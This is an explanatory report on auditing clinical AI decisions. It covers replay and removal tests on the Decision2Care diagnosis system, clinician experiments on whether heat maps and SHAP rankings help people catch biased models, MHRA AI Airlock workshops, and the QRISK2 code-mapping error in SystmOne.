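Based on the history alone, the leading diagnosis was cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, at 0.89. A clinician would spot the error at once, because the patient's gallbladder had already been removed. The history gave cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, and the model apparently treated the old diagnosis as current. A clinician could also see that the work-up continued after the abdominal scan, which reviewers at a morbidity and mortality conference would want to know.

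However, the researchers obtained these probabilities afterwards, by asking the model a separate question at each saved step, so they did not drive the work-up. The controller had acted on a different question, which was what step to take next. A reviewer who wants to know why it ordered the chest scan should look at the probabilities for that question. The final code comes from still other questions, and the answers don't always agree. Across all the work-ups, the correct disease ended at the top of the list of possible diagnoses 93.3% of the time, but the final code was correct only 86.5%.

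### What the system logs

For each step, Decision2Care logs the question, the patient's record at that point, the probability of every option and the rule the controller applied. It also logs the action, the results that came back and the final code. The patient's record includes laboratory values with their reference ranges and the text of imaging reports, so it works as an input snapshot.

A reviewer can therefore return to the point just after the abdominal scan and ask the model for its diagnosis again, without the chest scan. The reviewer can also ask something new, because Jev can score questions that nobody wrote in advance.

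In eight cases from the researchers' own tests, a formatting error removed the numbers from 11 laboratory results before the results reached the model. The chart alone would not have revealed this error.

The log also covers treatment. For a patient with appendicitis and a recorded allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the system first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. An allergy check flagged ceftriaxone and then its replacement, cefazolin. The third choice, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed the check. A pharmacist might dispute the flag on cefazolin because its side chains differ from those of cefaclor, and could point to the exact step they disagree with.

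Bao and colleagues do not list the model's version number among the log's contents. A hospital would have to add it before anyone could rely on a replay.

### Accuracy on past admissions

The researchers tested the system on 546 past emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 12 diseases. They left out admissions whose history revealed the diagnosis. They compared the system with MIRA-v2, an agent that reasons and orders tests by writing text, which they ran with three language models. Each system worked up every case five times.

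Decision2Care's mean accuracy was 86.5%. MIRA-v2's was 86.1% with GPT-OSS-120B, 89.9% with GLM-5 and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5, and it took more than 90 seconds per case. Choosing Decision2Care, which is easy to replay, over MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 would lower a hospital's accuracy on these cases by about five percentage points.

The averages hide some poor results. In the other seven diseases Decision2Care scored between 82% and 100%, but it struggled with these five:

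| Disease | Admissions | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) | 7 | 42.9% | 22.9–40.0% |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 45.7% | 37.1–53.3% |
| Heart failure | 13 | 64.6% | 78.5–81.5% |
| Heart attack | 13 | 69.2% | 83.1–86.2% |
| Cholecystitis | 129 | 77.7% | 81.2–91.0% |

Four of the five rows are based on very few patients. Cholecystitis has enough patients for a meaningful result, and most of the wrong answers for it (103 of 144) were gallstones without inflammation. That is a small error in medical coding, but it could matter a great deal to a patient who needs antibiotics.

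All the systems had to work from tests that doctors had done. Patients' charts contained reports for 72% of the CT scans that Decision2Care requested, but only 15% of the MRIs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system would manage a patient if it could order any test.

### Taking a finding away

A static log can show that a model received a raised lipase result and answered "pancreatitis". Lipase and amylase leak into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed, so the answer looks well founded. But the log doesn't show whether the model would have given the same answer without those enzyme results.

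Bao and colleagues tested this by removing one source of information from each patient's final record and repeating the diagnosis. Among the 37 pancreatitis cases with lipase or amylase results, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, or 20 patients. Removing any other source from the pancreatitis cases made no difference. Across all diseases, accuracy fell by 24.4 points without the CT reports and by 16.4 without the ultrasound reports, among patients who had each type of report. Removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

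The diagnoses therefore depended mostly on the findings that guidelines tell doctors to use. This is more direct evidence on the third audit question than any explanation the model could give. A reviewer could apply the same test to the case of the man with chest pain whose referral letter asked for admission. If removing the letter changed the advice while the troponin and electrocardiogram remained, the letter had determined the advice.

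Deleting a result differs from making it normal, because a missing test can itself carry information, as the old lactate results did for BEACON. Bao and colleagues also replaced the decisive results with normal ones and reran the whole work-up, and accuracy fell to 22.2%. A sound system's accuracy should fall in this test, because it should no longer diagnose appendicitis when the scan is normal.

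The deletion tests repeated only the final diagnosis, not the work-up before it. If the enzyme results had been missing from the start, the system might have ordered a scan and still reached the right answer. The fall of 54 points measures how much the final diagnosis depended on the enzyme results, given everything else already in the record.

### Four confident errors

After each work-up, the system runs one more yes-or-no check on whether the diagnosis is the patient's main one. Bao and colleagues treated the probability of yes as a measure of confidence and referred every case below 0.70 to a clinician. In the run they examined most closely, this left 269 of the 546 cases without review, and 265 of those diagnoses were correct. The rule also covered most of the system's weak areas, referring 20 of the 21 pneumonia cases and all 13 heart failure cases.

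All four confident errors concerned the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, confidence jumped after a single imaging report, from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When the researchers left out that type of scan, three of the four diagnoses were correct.

The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system adopted the radiologist's wording as its diagnosis. It never ordered lipase or amylase. When the researchers added the patient's actual lipase result, the diagnosis stayed the same but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. A doctor could have noticed the missing test by reading the log, without a replay.

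In one of the three corrected cases, the system's original answer was arguably not an error. A scan report from the day after a gallbladder operation described blood in the abdomen, and the system gave that as its diagnosis. The hospital had coded the case as cholecystitis, the reason for the operation. Removing the report made the system's answer match the hospital's code, but the report was accurate and a doctor would want to know about the bleeding. A removal test shows which information an answer depended on, but a clinician still has to decide whether the answer should have depended on it.

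The researchers also knew which four cases were wrong before they looked. A reviewer checking all 269 cases would not know this, and a sharp rise after one scan is not a warning sign, because the correct diagnosis of pulmonary embolism rose in the same way.

### Limits of a replay

Bao and colleagues used Jev 1.13.0 as an online service, so a hospital that relied on it could replay old cases only while TypeSafe kept that version running. Version 1.14.0 had a similar mean accuracy, 85.6%, but versions with similar averages can give different answers for individual patients. When the researchers replaced Jev with another model, PPLX decider, overall accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy for heart attack rose from 69% to 91%. PPLX decider and a third model ran on a single desktop machine, so a hospital could keep its own copy of a model whose weights are public.

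The same version can give different answers to the same case. When the researchers repeated their treatment questions on unchanged records, 73 of the 3,875 decisions to treat crossed the 0.5 threshold. In 95 of the 546 admissions, five complete work-ups did not all reach the same diagnosis. A reviewer should therefore first replay the unaltered case several times to see how much the answer varies without any change. If removing a potassium result then moves a probability only from 0.51 to 0.49, the reviewer cannot tell whether that result mattered. The format of the record also affects the answers, and accuracy fell by about two points when laboratory results came without reference ranges or flags for abnormal values.

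Findings that support the same diagnosis can hide each other's effect. Suppose a patient has a high lipase, a high amylase and a scan showing an inflamed pancreas. If a reviewer removes either enzyme result alone, the other still supports the diagnosis, so the reviewer might conclude that neither mattered. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the two enzymes together, but they did not report removing the enzymes and the scans at once. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of findings, so the reviewer needs enough medical knowledge to choose which ones to test.

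A clinician also cannot tell from the probability of 0.96 for pulmonary embolism which words in the chest report raised it, or whether the model used the recent surgery. The clinician cannot assume that 0.96 means a 96% chance either, because the system's mean confidence in its diagnoses was 0.65 although 86.5% of them were correct. Bao and colleagues say a hospital would have to check the probabilities against its own patients.

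Finally, somebody has to build a screen where a clinician can remove a result and see the new answer. The researchers have published the system's core code and a website of recorded examples, but they ran the removal tests themselves, as programmers.

### Who has audited cases with it

Three intensive care clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed Decision2Care's predictions of death in 72 cases. They did not review its diagnoses. Each clinician first made a prediction from the full chart, then saw which records the system had read, in what order and with what probabilities. They did not know what had happened to the patient.

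In 91% of the 216 reviews, the clinicians found that the system had missed no essential record, and in 84% they called its prediction at least defensible. A review took a median of 1.2 minutes. These figures suggest a clinician can follow the log quickly. They don't show that the log helps anyone catch a mistake, because the researchers had chosen cases so that 46% of the 90-day predictions were wrong. One reviewer called 69% of the predictions defensible, while another called 93% defensible.

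No clinician from outside the team appears to have published an audit of cases using the system. Bao and colleagues call for studies of how clinicians would use the record and whether it would change their decisions.

### Whether to log or to rerun

The preprint *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues against checking generative AI by running it again. Language models give varying answers and depend heavily on their surroundings, so the preprint considers identical reruns unrealistic and not especially useful. It argues that medical AI should aim instead to be auditable through good logs, with more detail where the risk is higher. Even if models became perfectly repeatable, people checking an output would still need to know which version produced it, from what inputs and settings, and under whose supervision.

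This argument correctly puts the log first, since a rerun depends on it and cannot recover an answer that nobody saved. It is also strongest for its main subject, AI-assisted writing and explanation, where an editor can learn little about the first draft from a second one.

A removal test can still show that a finding mattered when reruns vary, provided that removing the finding changes the answers by more than they vary between runs of the same case. Someone could run a case 20 times as recorded and 20 times without the lipase, then compare the two sets of answers. With Decision2Care, the 40 runs would take about a minute and a half. With MIRA-v2, at the speeds and prices Bao and colleagues measured, they would take roughly an hour and cost between $1.50 and $6, which is affordable for a case that has harmed someone. The MIRA-v2 answers would be harder to compare, because an agent that writes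 its own steps may order different tests each time.

Reruns become impossible when a vendor retires a model or changes it without notice, or when the model consulted websites that have since changed. Because the log is then the only record left, a hospital should keep it whether or not it expects to replay decisions, and treat replay as an extra while the model is still available.

### Unsafe steps behind a correct diagnosis

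Bao and colleagues scored diagnoses at the end of the work-up, which can miss flaws in how a diagnosis was reached. In the heart attack cases, only 52% of the work-ups included a troponin result or an electrocardiogram, although the researchers had excluded patients with no troponin on record. Yet 69% ended in the correct diagnosis, so at least 17% were correct without either test, and a cardiologist would object to skipping both even when the diagnosis was right.

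*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how common such routes are, but did not test Decision2Care. The study used 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the Boston hospital's database, and 108 teaching cases from a public collection called ASCENT. The researchers replayed each case in stages, so that an AI system saw only what clinicians could have known by that point and had to state its diagnosis, tests, treatment and discharge plans. They tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on the others.

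Clinicians then rated a sample of 300 complete work-ups. Three of them scored each decision independently, and a senior physician settled large disagreements. The clinicians called a decision potentially unsafe if following it could plausibly lead to significant harm, such as a dangerous delay in treatment.

| Source | Correct final diagnoses reached through at least one potentially unsafe decision | 95% confidence interval |
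|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% |
| Boston database | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% |
| ASCENT teaching cases | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those work-ups included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent, followed by settling on a diagnosis too early.

The percentages depend partly on how many decisions each case contained. If every decision had a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, 36% of cases with two decisions would contain at least one unsafe decision, compared with 67% of cases with five. The ASCENT cases averaged 2.7 stages and the Boston cases 5.8, so the gap between their percentages doesn't show that the systems were that much worse on real patients. Chen and colleagues did not rate the decisions of the patients' own doctors, who might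 also have done badly on this measure.

Hindsight may have raised the figures as well. The raters knew each patient's final diagnosis, though the researchers told them to judge each step on the evidence then available and to accept reasonable alternatives. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that such instructions may not prevent this bias.

### A language model as the judge

Clinicians could not rate every decision, so Chen and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, score all of them. The model rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the clinicians' standard. Agreement between the two was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages in the table come from the clinicians' ratings, and the model's scores were used mainly to select work-ups for them to review. A hospital that used such a model by itself would give its reviewers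 many false alarms and might still miss some decisions that clinicians would consider potentially unsafe.

The clinicians were not much more consistent. In a pilot, ten of them rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether a decision risked significant harm was 0.16. Even when a log gives reviewers the same facts about a step, one doctor may consider a day's delay in giving a drug dangerous while another considers it ordinary practice.

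Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting a faulty step. They went back to the first error in 150 work-ups and let the system continue with different feedback. Telling it only to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6%. But the system made a new and unrelated unsafe decision within the next two stages after 30.2% of the explanations, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider. The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. The systems may have kept following advice that fitted the earlier evidence after new results made it outdated, so a reviewer who corrects one step also needs to see the steps that follow.

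## Tests of clinicians: do explanations help them catch a wrong AI?

Most reviewers will not be able to remove a finding and rerun the model. They are more likely to have an explanation in the record, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a ranking of the inputs. Researchers have tested whether such explanations help clinicians notice a wrong output, but mostly when the clinicians were diagnosing or treating a patient, not reviewing a decision afterwards.

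### Biased models and heat maps

The best-known of these tests is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It ran between April 2022 and January 2023 and used models that read X-rays, so it predates the language models clinicians use now.

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each case included the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

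Each participant diagnosed two patients unaided, to establish a baseline, and six with an AI model's estimates. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone. For three of the six patients, the estimates came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

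Unaided, the participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models therefore did much more harm than the accurate ones did good. Heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but this was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps might have made matters slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage. The experiment gives hospitals no grounds for relying on heat maps as protection against a biased model, though it doesn't prove that they are useless.

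The fall in accuracy is also good evidence of automation bias, because participants had the same kinds of information for every patient and were 73% accurate without help.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes two of the maps. For a patient with pneumonia, the accurate model's map covered part of the lung. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its map, for a patient without pneumonia, highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density can be a sign of old age. Some participants still diagnosed that patient with pneumonia.

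So the biased model's map did contain a clue to its fault, and clinicians still followed the model. This differs from the problem with language models' stated reasons, which may leave out what produced the answer. Jabbour's view was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Some participants may have taken the colours as advice on where to look, not as a sign of what the model had used.

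### How heat maps and rankings work

A common way to make a heat map is a method called Grad-CAM. Networks that read X-rays scan the image for small patterns, such as an edge or a patch of haze, and record where each pattern occurs on a coarse grid. Grad-CAM takes the model's score for one diagnosis and calculates how much the score would change if the values in each grid changed slightly. It then combines the grids:

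Weight of a pattern = average, over all cells in its grid, of the change in the score per unit change in the cell

Heat in a cell = sum, over all patterns, of weight × value in that cell (or zero if the sum is negative)

The software stretches the result over the X-ray and colours it. A typical grid has 7 by 7 cells, so on an image 35 cm wide, each cell covers a square 5 cm across. That square may contain lung, a rib and part of the heart's outline, and the map doesn't show which of them mattered.

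The map also doesn't show how the model interpreted the highlighted area. Fluid from heart failure and inflammation from pneumonia can both appear as haze in the lower lung, so a model that mistakes one for the other may highlight the same spot a radiologist would examine. The bones highlighted in Jabbour and colleagues' example were an unusually clear warning because they lie outside the lungs. If the model had estimated age from changes in the lungs instead, the map would have looked sensible.

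Rankings of inputs have similar weaknesses. SHAP scores each input by how much the prediction changes when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a sepsis model's average prediction is a 10% risk. For one patient, it predicts 16% given only lactate, 12% given only heart rate, and 32% given both. Lactate adds 6 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its average is 13. Heart rate adds 2 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its average is 9.

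On their own, the two results would add only 8 points. The other 14 come from their combination, which the ranking does not show, so a clinician would probably read the ranking as two separate warnings. The software also has to fill in values for the inputs it treats as unknown. It usually takes them from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient would have.

Even a ranking that accurately reflects the model can fail to reveal the error. In the enoxaparin case, creatinine would affect the recommended dose whether the program received the old value of 1.1 or the new value of 2.3. A pharmacist who saw creatinine near the top of the list might feel reassured, even though the error was in the creatinine value itself.

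### What other experiments add

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and practice alone might explain it, since the stages always came in the same order.

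These figures agree with Jabbour and colleagues' finding that a heat map adds little to an accurate prediction. They are less informative about errors, because they average cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

Other studies in the review measured opinions. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and ease of understanding. High trust is not necessarily good, because a clinician who trusts the map from a biased model is worse off. In another study, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and to a kind of heat map. A counterfactual shows how the input would have to differ for the model to give another answer. This resembles the removal tests on Decision2Care and may suit a reviewer better than a coloured area does, but clinicians may not share the preference.

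*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports an experiment that kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but scrambled its explanation, so that each feature was listed with another feature's contribution. Experts checked that none of the scrambled explanations happened to describe a plausible but rare patient. Clinicians chose a dose on their own, then after seeing the AI's dose, and then after also seeing the scrambled explanation, without being told it was faulty. This design can show whether explanations inform clinicians or only persuade them. If a scrambled explanation raises clinicians' confidence as much as a real one, they are not learning anything from the explanation. The experiment used only ten cases, too few to settle whether they were.

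Language models' explanations are arguably less helpful than heat maps for catching errors. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, many explanations left out the planted hint, so a clinician reading one would have had no visible clue like the highlighted bones. The clinician could still catch the error through medical knowledge, but wouldn't need the explanation to do so.

### Rising agreement in Glasgow

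Automation bias may also show up in a hospital's records. In the AI Airlock programme, developers and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) test medical AI together. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a trial of FAMOS, a dashboard that tracks how often staff agree with an AI system. In the trial, four readers in Glasgow and four in Leeds read chest X-rays with AI suggestions.

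The Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. The Glasgow readers also reported more positive findings as time went on, a significant difference from Leeds. All four Glasgow readers were trainees who worked irregular hours, including nights. The Leeds readers worked nine to five, and three had more than ten years' experience.

The report's executive summary states that the pilot found over-reliance at one hospital and lists fatigue, time pressure and inexperience among the causes. The detailed results support a weaker claim. They come from an interim analysis, and the researchers warn that one reader could have produced most of the trend. The two groups differed in both experience and working hours, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors. Readers who have learned that a system is usually right should also agree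 with it more often, so to demonstrate automation bias, the researchers would need to count how often readers accepted wrong suggestions.

A reviewer looking at one Glasgow X-ray would see only that the radiologist agreed with the AI, not whether the radiologist had read the image carefully. To see the trend, someone has to pool the records and separate them by reader.

### The AI Airlock workshop on explanations

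On 18 March 2025 the MHRA held an online workshop about explanations for different users of medical AI. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants came from the regulator, the health service, the national clinical guidelines body (NICE), universities and industry. The event, which the agency calls a simulation, was a structured discussion and did not measure whether participants could catch a wrong recommendation. Agency staff took notes instead of recording it, and MHRA describes the findings as exploratory. It published them in October 2025 and states in *AI Airlock simulation workshops* (2025) that they are not formal guidance.

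The main example was OncoFlow, software that prepares cases for the meetings at which cancer specialists agree on treatment. One part extracts facts from pathology and scan reports, and another matches them to treatment guidelines. Participants considered three ways of explaining it:

- a written statement of how the software works in general;
- a flowchart of the steps from one patient's data to the recommendation;
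- a bar chart, made with SHAP, of the words in a report that most affected the extracted facts.

Participants thought the flowchart could be a useful starting point for a clinician, even if it took time to read at first. They identified what a good one would need, such as the sources of the information and any gaps in it. They also recognised that an explanation drawn from the record would omit a patient's preferences or home circumstances if nobody had written them down.

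Participants were less sure how anyone would detect an error in the software's logic. Some warned that using a second AI to check the first could add new risks, and one asked how a person would know which was right if the two disagreed, or whether both were wrong. Participants also pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining, and that the factors these methods identify may not match clinical reasoning.

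One suggestion was to check whether an explanation agrees with what clinicians find plausible from experience. This would catch a pneumonia map centred on the collarbones, but not a plausible explanation of a wrong answer. OncoFlow could easily produce one. In its tests, the SHAP analysis found that the most influential features were distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) and HER2 status (a tumour marker that helps doctors choose drugs), both of which an oncologist would find plausible. But the extraction model was at most 90% accurate, and if it misread a patient's HER2 status, the ranking might look just as plausible.

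A reviewer needs the pathology report to find that mistake. OncoFlow logs its recommendations, users' interactions and source documents, each with its own identifier, and enters a missing value as "Not Reported" instead of guessing. These records are probably more useful for an audit than the bar chart.

Clinicians nonetheless want explanations. In the OncoFlow project's survey of 16 clinicians, 12 said understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, 15 valued knowing how the model weighted clinical features, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons. The MHRA takes the answer about weighting as support for tools such as SHAP and LIME. That answer shows demand for such tools, but not that they help clinicians catch errors.

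Another project in the pilot tested a language model that answers clinical questions from British guidelines. It produced no hallucinations (plausible but false statements) on 436 questions, while ChatGPT-4o produced 23. Nineteen trainee general practitioners later tried it in a live session. The evaluation did not establish the minimum explanation clinicians need to trust the answers, but suggested that it varies with their knowledge, familiarity with the patient and comfort with digital tools.

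The pilot report recommends that the regulator's guidance should:

- ask developers to suit explanations to the clinical question, the risk and the time available;
- encourage models to show what they left out as well as what they used;
- encourage confidence indicators;
- strengthen requirements for training users.

Workshop participants also wanted a standard template for written statements, and screens that start with a summary and let users open further detail. They recommended carefully testing explanation tools with the people who will use them. Jabbour and colleagues' results are the strongest argument for such testing, because without it the heat maps in that experiment might have seemed adequate.

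### A proposed framework for the NHS

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes making such explanations part of the health service's safety paperwork. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the framework is not NHS policy. The framework builds on two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, which require a log of possible hazards and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. These standards assume that software behaves predictably and do not specify what evidence an AI system should supply about how it reaches its outputs. Gigiu would add explanations at five stages, from the first list of hazards to monitoring after release, for clinical safety officers to use as evidence.

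The worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. A SHAP analysis shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety officer records this as a hazard, the developers retrain the model, and a second analysis shows better-balanced weights. LIME explanations then confirm that individual predictions fit the expected physiology.

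The example shows where the evidence would go in the paperwork, but because it is simulated, it cannot show that a safety officer would find a real fault this way. In the example, more weight on lactate also counts as an improvement. BEACON is a reason for caution, because it apparently relied in part on when doctors had ordered the lactate test, yet a ranking with lactate at the top would have looked right to most clinicians.

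Gigiu's idea of tracking explanations over time is more promising. If a model that used to depend mostly on blood pressure starts to depend on the time of day, something has probably changed in the model or its data. Someone reviewing single cases would be unlikely to notice. The comparison needs an analyst, but no single explanation has to be exactly right.

### Do clinicians need an explanation at all?

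One side argues that clinicians answer for their decisions and must be able to say why they relied on a tool. Liability is part of the reason, and the MHRA refers to earlier workshops where clinicians raised it. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* argues that recommendations must be interpretable for clinicians to trust them, especially in emergencies such as shock. It cites a model that detected a mechanical ventilation problem with 90% accuracy but whose decisions clinicians might struggle to interpret. Abgrall and colleagues add that explanations can reveal harmful patterns. They also say clinicians should have a role in evaluating AI, which they compare to reporting the side effects of drugs.

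Jabbour and colleagues' experiment weakens the claim that explanations protect patients at the bedside. It has less bearing on the claim about responsibility, because a committee can question a doctor about a recorded reason for following the AI even if the doctor was wrong.

McCradden and Stedman take the opposing view and treat an AI output as one piece of evidence among many. On this view, the clinician mainly needs to know how well the tool performs, much as doctors prescribe some drugs that work in trials although nobody is sure how. The seven questions for clinicians in *From Algorithm to Bedside* fit this approach, although the paper does not argue against explanations. They cover matters such as the patients in the study, the comparison, what happens when the model is wrong and who is accountable, but not how the model reached an individual output.

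These questions can expose serious faults. One is how the developers defined what the model predicts. For Epic's original sepsis model, the answer would have shown a hospital that the model might detect sepsis later than its doctors. But validation only measures performance on the patients and practices studied. It may not reveal that a model relies on a priest's visit, and it can understate the effect of old lactate results, as it did with BEACON.

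Others would avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read directly. Such models are a realistic choice for a risk score with a few numerical inputs, but less so for reading free text. The regulator's earlier work, as summarised at the workshop, called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. But OncoFlow's readable, rule-based program performed poorly on complex pathology and scan reports, where language models did much better, although it could extract dates and numbers. Simple models can also perform badly, as Epic's original sepsis score, a weighted sum, did in Michigan.

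### From the bedside to an audit

The dispute mostly concerns clinicians who have a patient in front of them, but each position implies a different record for an auditor.

If clinicians must justify their reliance on AI, the log should keep the explanation as displayed and the clinician's reason for following or rejecting the output. The stored explanation is then evidence about the clinician's decision, because it shows what information they had, but it is still weak evidence of what caused the output.

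If validation and judgement are enough, the log does not need to include heat maps. The auditor needs the input snapshot, the validation results for the version in use and the hospital's own count of errors. With these, a clinician could judge whether an output was acceptable and whether the system had the right information. Engineers would have to test whether the model's outputs depended on the right things, both before release and at intervals afterwards.

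If the model is readable, the auditor needs the inputs and the formula in use on the day of the decision. A clinician could then recalculate the score and see directly how it depended on each input.

Auditors might also use explanations better than treating clinicians do. Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were diagnosing patients. An auditor can check specifically whether the model relied on the right part of the X-ray, and might then easily notice a map that highlights the collarbones. Auditors also have more time, and can ask an engineer to rerun the model if a map looks odd.

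However, an auditor usually knows the outcome. Once it is clear the patient never had pneumonia, the highlighted bones look like an obvious warning and the doctor who ignored them looks careless. The experiment suggests that many ordinary colleagues would have made the same mistake, which is a reason for leniency.

Clinicians may need little help to recognise clearly unsafe advice when asked to judge it. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, three doctors designed six simulated patients with sepsis, some with safe AI recommendations for fluids and blood pressure drugs and some with unsafe ones. In a pilot with other doctors, agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings was 93%. The cases were common types of sepsis, and real disputes may be less clear-cut.

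No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help retrospective auditors. The closest is the review of Decision2Care by three of its co-authors, but all three saw the system's log, so there was no comparison group. A proper test would plant known faults in a set of logs, hide the outcomes, and show explanations to a random half of the reviewers. It would have to count both the faults reviewers found and the sound decisions they wrongly condemned, because an explanation that made reviewers suspicious of everything would also increase the number of faults they found.

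## Published code and weights: the QRISK2 error

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Nottingham University and EMIS, a supplier of medical record systems, released it as open-source software that anyone could build into their own programs for free, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 goes open source* (2010). Doctors could also use it on a public website. Despite this openness, the copy in the record system used by about 2,600 British general practices miscalculated some patients' risk for years.

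Small errors in the score could affect treatment. In 2014 NICE, the national guidelines body, lowered the risk at which doctors should offer statins from 20% to 10%. It also told them to use only QRISK2 for patients up to age 84, according to Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs).

### What went wrong in SystmOne

British GPs record diagnoses and habits such as smoking with short standard codes. In SystmOne, a record system made by TPP, the QRISK2 calculator could fill in its form from those codes. But QRISK2 used Read 2 codes and SystmOne used a different version, CTV3, so the software had to translate between them. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that, according to TPP, the tool lacked some clinical codes before TPP built it into SystmOne, and mistakes in the translation made the problem worse.

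The QRISK2 formula was sound. In *QRISK2 review process*, a letter from NHS England to practices, Geddes explained that the error did not affect scores when doctors cleared the form and typed in the values themselves. The regulator, MHRA (2016), confirmed that faulty code mapping caused the error and that scores could be too high or too low. Neither the regulator nor TPP appears to have published a list of the risk factors involved.

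Some of the errors dated from 2009, before the open-source release, and remained for six years after it. TPP identified them in April 2016 and reported them to the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which ran the health service's data systems. The MHRA learned of them on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016). TPP then disabled the calculator on the MHRA's orders, and the MHRA announced on 9 June that the problem was fixed.

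It is unclear what led TPP to find the error. According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, GP leaders said that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before the tool went offline. Somebody may therefore have had doubts before April. The MHRA said it would look into whether the tool had stayed active for too long.

TPP estimated that the error affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 per practice, and Pulse later reported a figure closer to 300,000. Nobody seems to have published how many of these patients a doctor reviewed. In June 2016, half of practices had not started their reviews. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP, if they checked the patient's record and told the patient the plan.

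### How one wrong entry changes a score

QRISK3, an updated formula that came out in 2017, shows how this kind of error works. It has more inputs than QRISK2 but gives smoking and diabetes similar weight. In the code published by ClinRisk (2017), the company that developed the software, the formula for a man is:

Ten-year risk (%) = 100 × (1 − 0.9773^m)

The number 0.9773 is the chance that a reference man, with average measurements and none of the listed conditions, goes ten years without heart disease or a stroke. The multiplier m is the ratio of this patient's hazard to the reference man's.

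The example patient is an invented white man of 55 with a body mass index of 27, a cholesterol ratio of 4 and a systolic blood pressure of 130 (with a standard deviation of 9 between readings), living in an area of roughly average deprivation. If he doesn't smoke and has no diabetes or other listed condition, m is 3.02, mostly because of his age, and his risk is 6.7%. At his age, smoking 10 to 19 cigarettes a day multiplies m by 1.67, and type 2 diabetes multiplies it by 1.90. The table shows what happens if the software passes on the wrong facts about him.

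| What is true of the man | What the formula received | Correct score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, non-smoker | No diabetes, non-smoker | 12.4% | 6.7% |
| No diabetes, non-smoker | No diabetes, 10–19 cigarettes a day | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| Type 2 diabetes, 15 cigarettes a day | No diabetes, non-smoker | 19.8% | 6.7% |

In the first and third rows, he falls below the 10% threshold and may miss out on a statin. In the second, he may take one he doesn't need. In all three cases, an engineer could read every line of the code and find nothing wrong.

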